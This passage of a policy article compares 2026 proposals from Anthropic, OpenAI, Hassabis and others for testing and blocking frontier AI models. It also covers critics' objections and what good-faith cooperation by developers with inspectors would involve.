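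Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill wouldn't let the government block a model likely to kill only a few people, or one used for fraud. A high threshold is easier to defend for an emergency shutdown than for ordinary safety rules, but the bill's ban on action by other agencies could leave officials with few ways to stop a model that causes smaller harms.

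On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law that would cover only frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

1. Developers would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
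3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable new model couldn't help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei suggested that an agency such as CAISI should set the levels in the fifth principle, but he gave no figures. His second principle would let regulators act much earlier than the October bill would. He also changed course on state laws. Zvi quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

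### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once the agency had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks. The proposal would give the government much less power than the licensing agency Altman asked for in 2023.

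In a critical commentary that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) pointed out that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them. A law could avoid this gap by keeping state rules in force until CAISI had shown that it could do the work. Khan also noted that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term.

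On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that they suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity doesn't directly measure whether a model can break into a network.

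In July, Hassabis proposed a new standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American securities dealers under federal supervision. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that AI companies would provide most of its funding and independent experts would sit on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body, though access to the American market is a strong incentive.

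Elon Musk of xAI has been less specific. He called the Hassabis plan a good starting point and wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this didn't commit him to any specific policy. Musk supported California's SB 1047, but xAI later sued over Colorado's AI law. Meta opposed SB 1047 and signed the White House Accord, which suggests that it prefers voluntary measures.

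Nvidia also signed the Accord, but tighter export rules would affect it more than AI model testing would. The National reports that Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills strengthening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and that Nvidia said the same day that it was expanding its national security and control programmes. The chip bills would cost Nvidia sales and slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so Amodei's support for them is weak evidence of what he would accept for his own company.

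| Proposal in 2026 | Who would test | Who could block a model | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later a government agency | An agency or a court, depending on the option | They survive unless strong federal rules replace them |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, with private assessors it certifies | Nobody except the developer | Those on the same frontier risks fall |
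| Hassabis's plan, July | An industry-funded standards body | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and paid by developers | A federal judge | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incidents fall |
| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Regulators | States can mostly go further |
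| Altman and Brockman's post, November | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Too weak, or self-serving?

Some critics want to stop the most advanced AI instead of inspecting it. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Casar renewed the call for a ban after Amodei published his principles. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

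Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They argued that companies would continue the same dangerous work with official approval. If they are right, the power to block models would do little good, because inspectors wouldn't know which ones to block. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objected more narrowly that waits of 60 to 90 days would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

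Other critics think developers are asking for rules that suit them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors, the familiar "moat" charge. Freedom Bunker reports that he also accused Amodei of ignoring the danger from officials who could switch AI off. That accusation is unfair, because Anthropic's June framework proposed equal treatment of developers and quick appeals to a court. The revenue and spending thresholds would also exempt small companies, at least until they reached the frontier.

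Dario Amodei's proposals for AI regulation also face political opposition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back China, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto). Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

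Charlie Bullock of LawAI compared Anthropic's essays with its lobbying. In October he called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By 30 November he was harsher, noting that although he liked Amodei's essay, the only federal bill the company had promoted was not designed to do what the essay recommended. He challenged Anthropic to support a strong bill based on the five principles. That would be a good test because the company would have to choose between its October and November positions.

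### Cooperating in good faith

A cooperating developer gives inspectors the model early enough for their findings to affect its release. It provides the version it intends to sell, reports later changes, and lets testers switch off safeguards when they need to measure what the model can do. Zvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A company can limit copying for that reason, but it should tell readers of the evaluation what the evaluators couldn't examine.

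The records a developer gives inspectors must include unfavourable results and the documents its managers use. Zvi says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy. A developer with two frameworks should give inspectors both. Complete records may help someone sue the developer, but withholding them may lead inspectors to repeat the FAA's mistake of approving software without knowing about a worrying test.

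Employees must be able to speak to inspectors without asking permission, and managers must not punish them for doing so through pay, promotion or dismissal. Anthropic's framework calls for anonymous channels inside the company and would ban contract clauses that stop staff from reporting concerns to the government. A developer can remove such clauses from its own contracts without a new law.

A developer should also report incidents before it fully understands them. Both California's law and Anthropic's framework allow 15 days, but a victim may need to secure its systems within hours. A short warning on the first day, followed by a fuller report, would help both the victim and the authority. The developer should also report serious near misses, since the framework copies much of California's narrow definition of an incident and might not cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

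A developer can still oppose rules it thinks are bad by publishing its objections, testifying against a bill or suing. Anthropic published its June framework, so anyone could criticise it, but the public learned of its October bill only when Politico obtained a copy. The company then declined to say how widely it had circulated the draft. It could have published the draft on the day it first showed it to a member of Congress, and explained why the bill was narrower than the framework.
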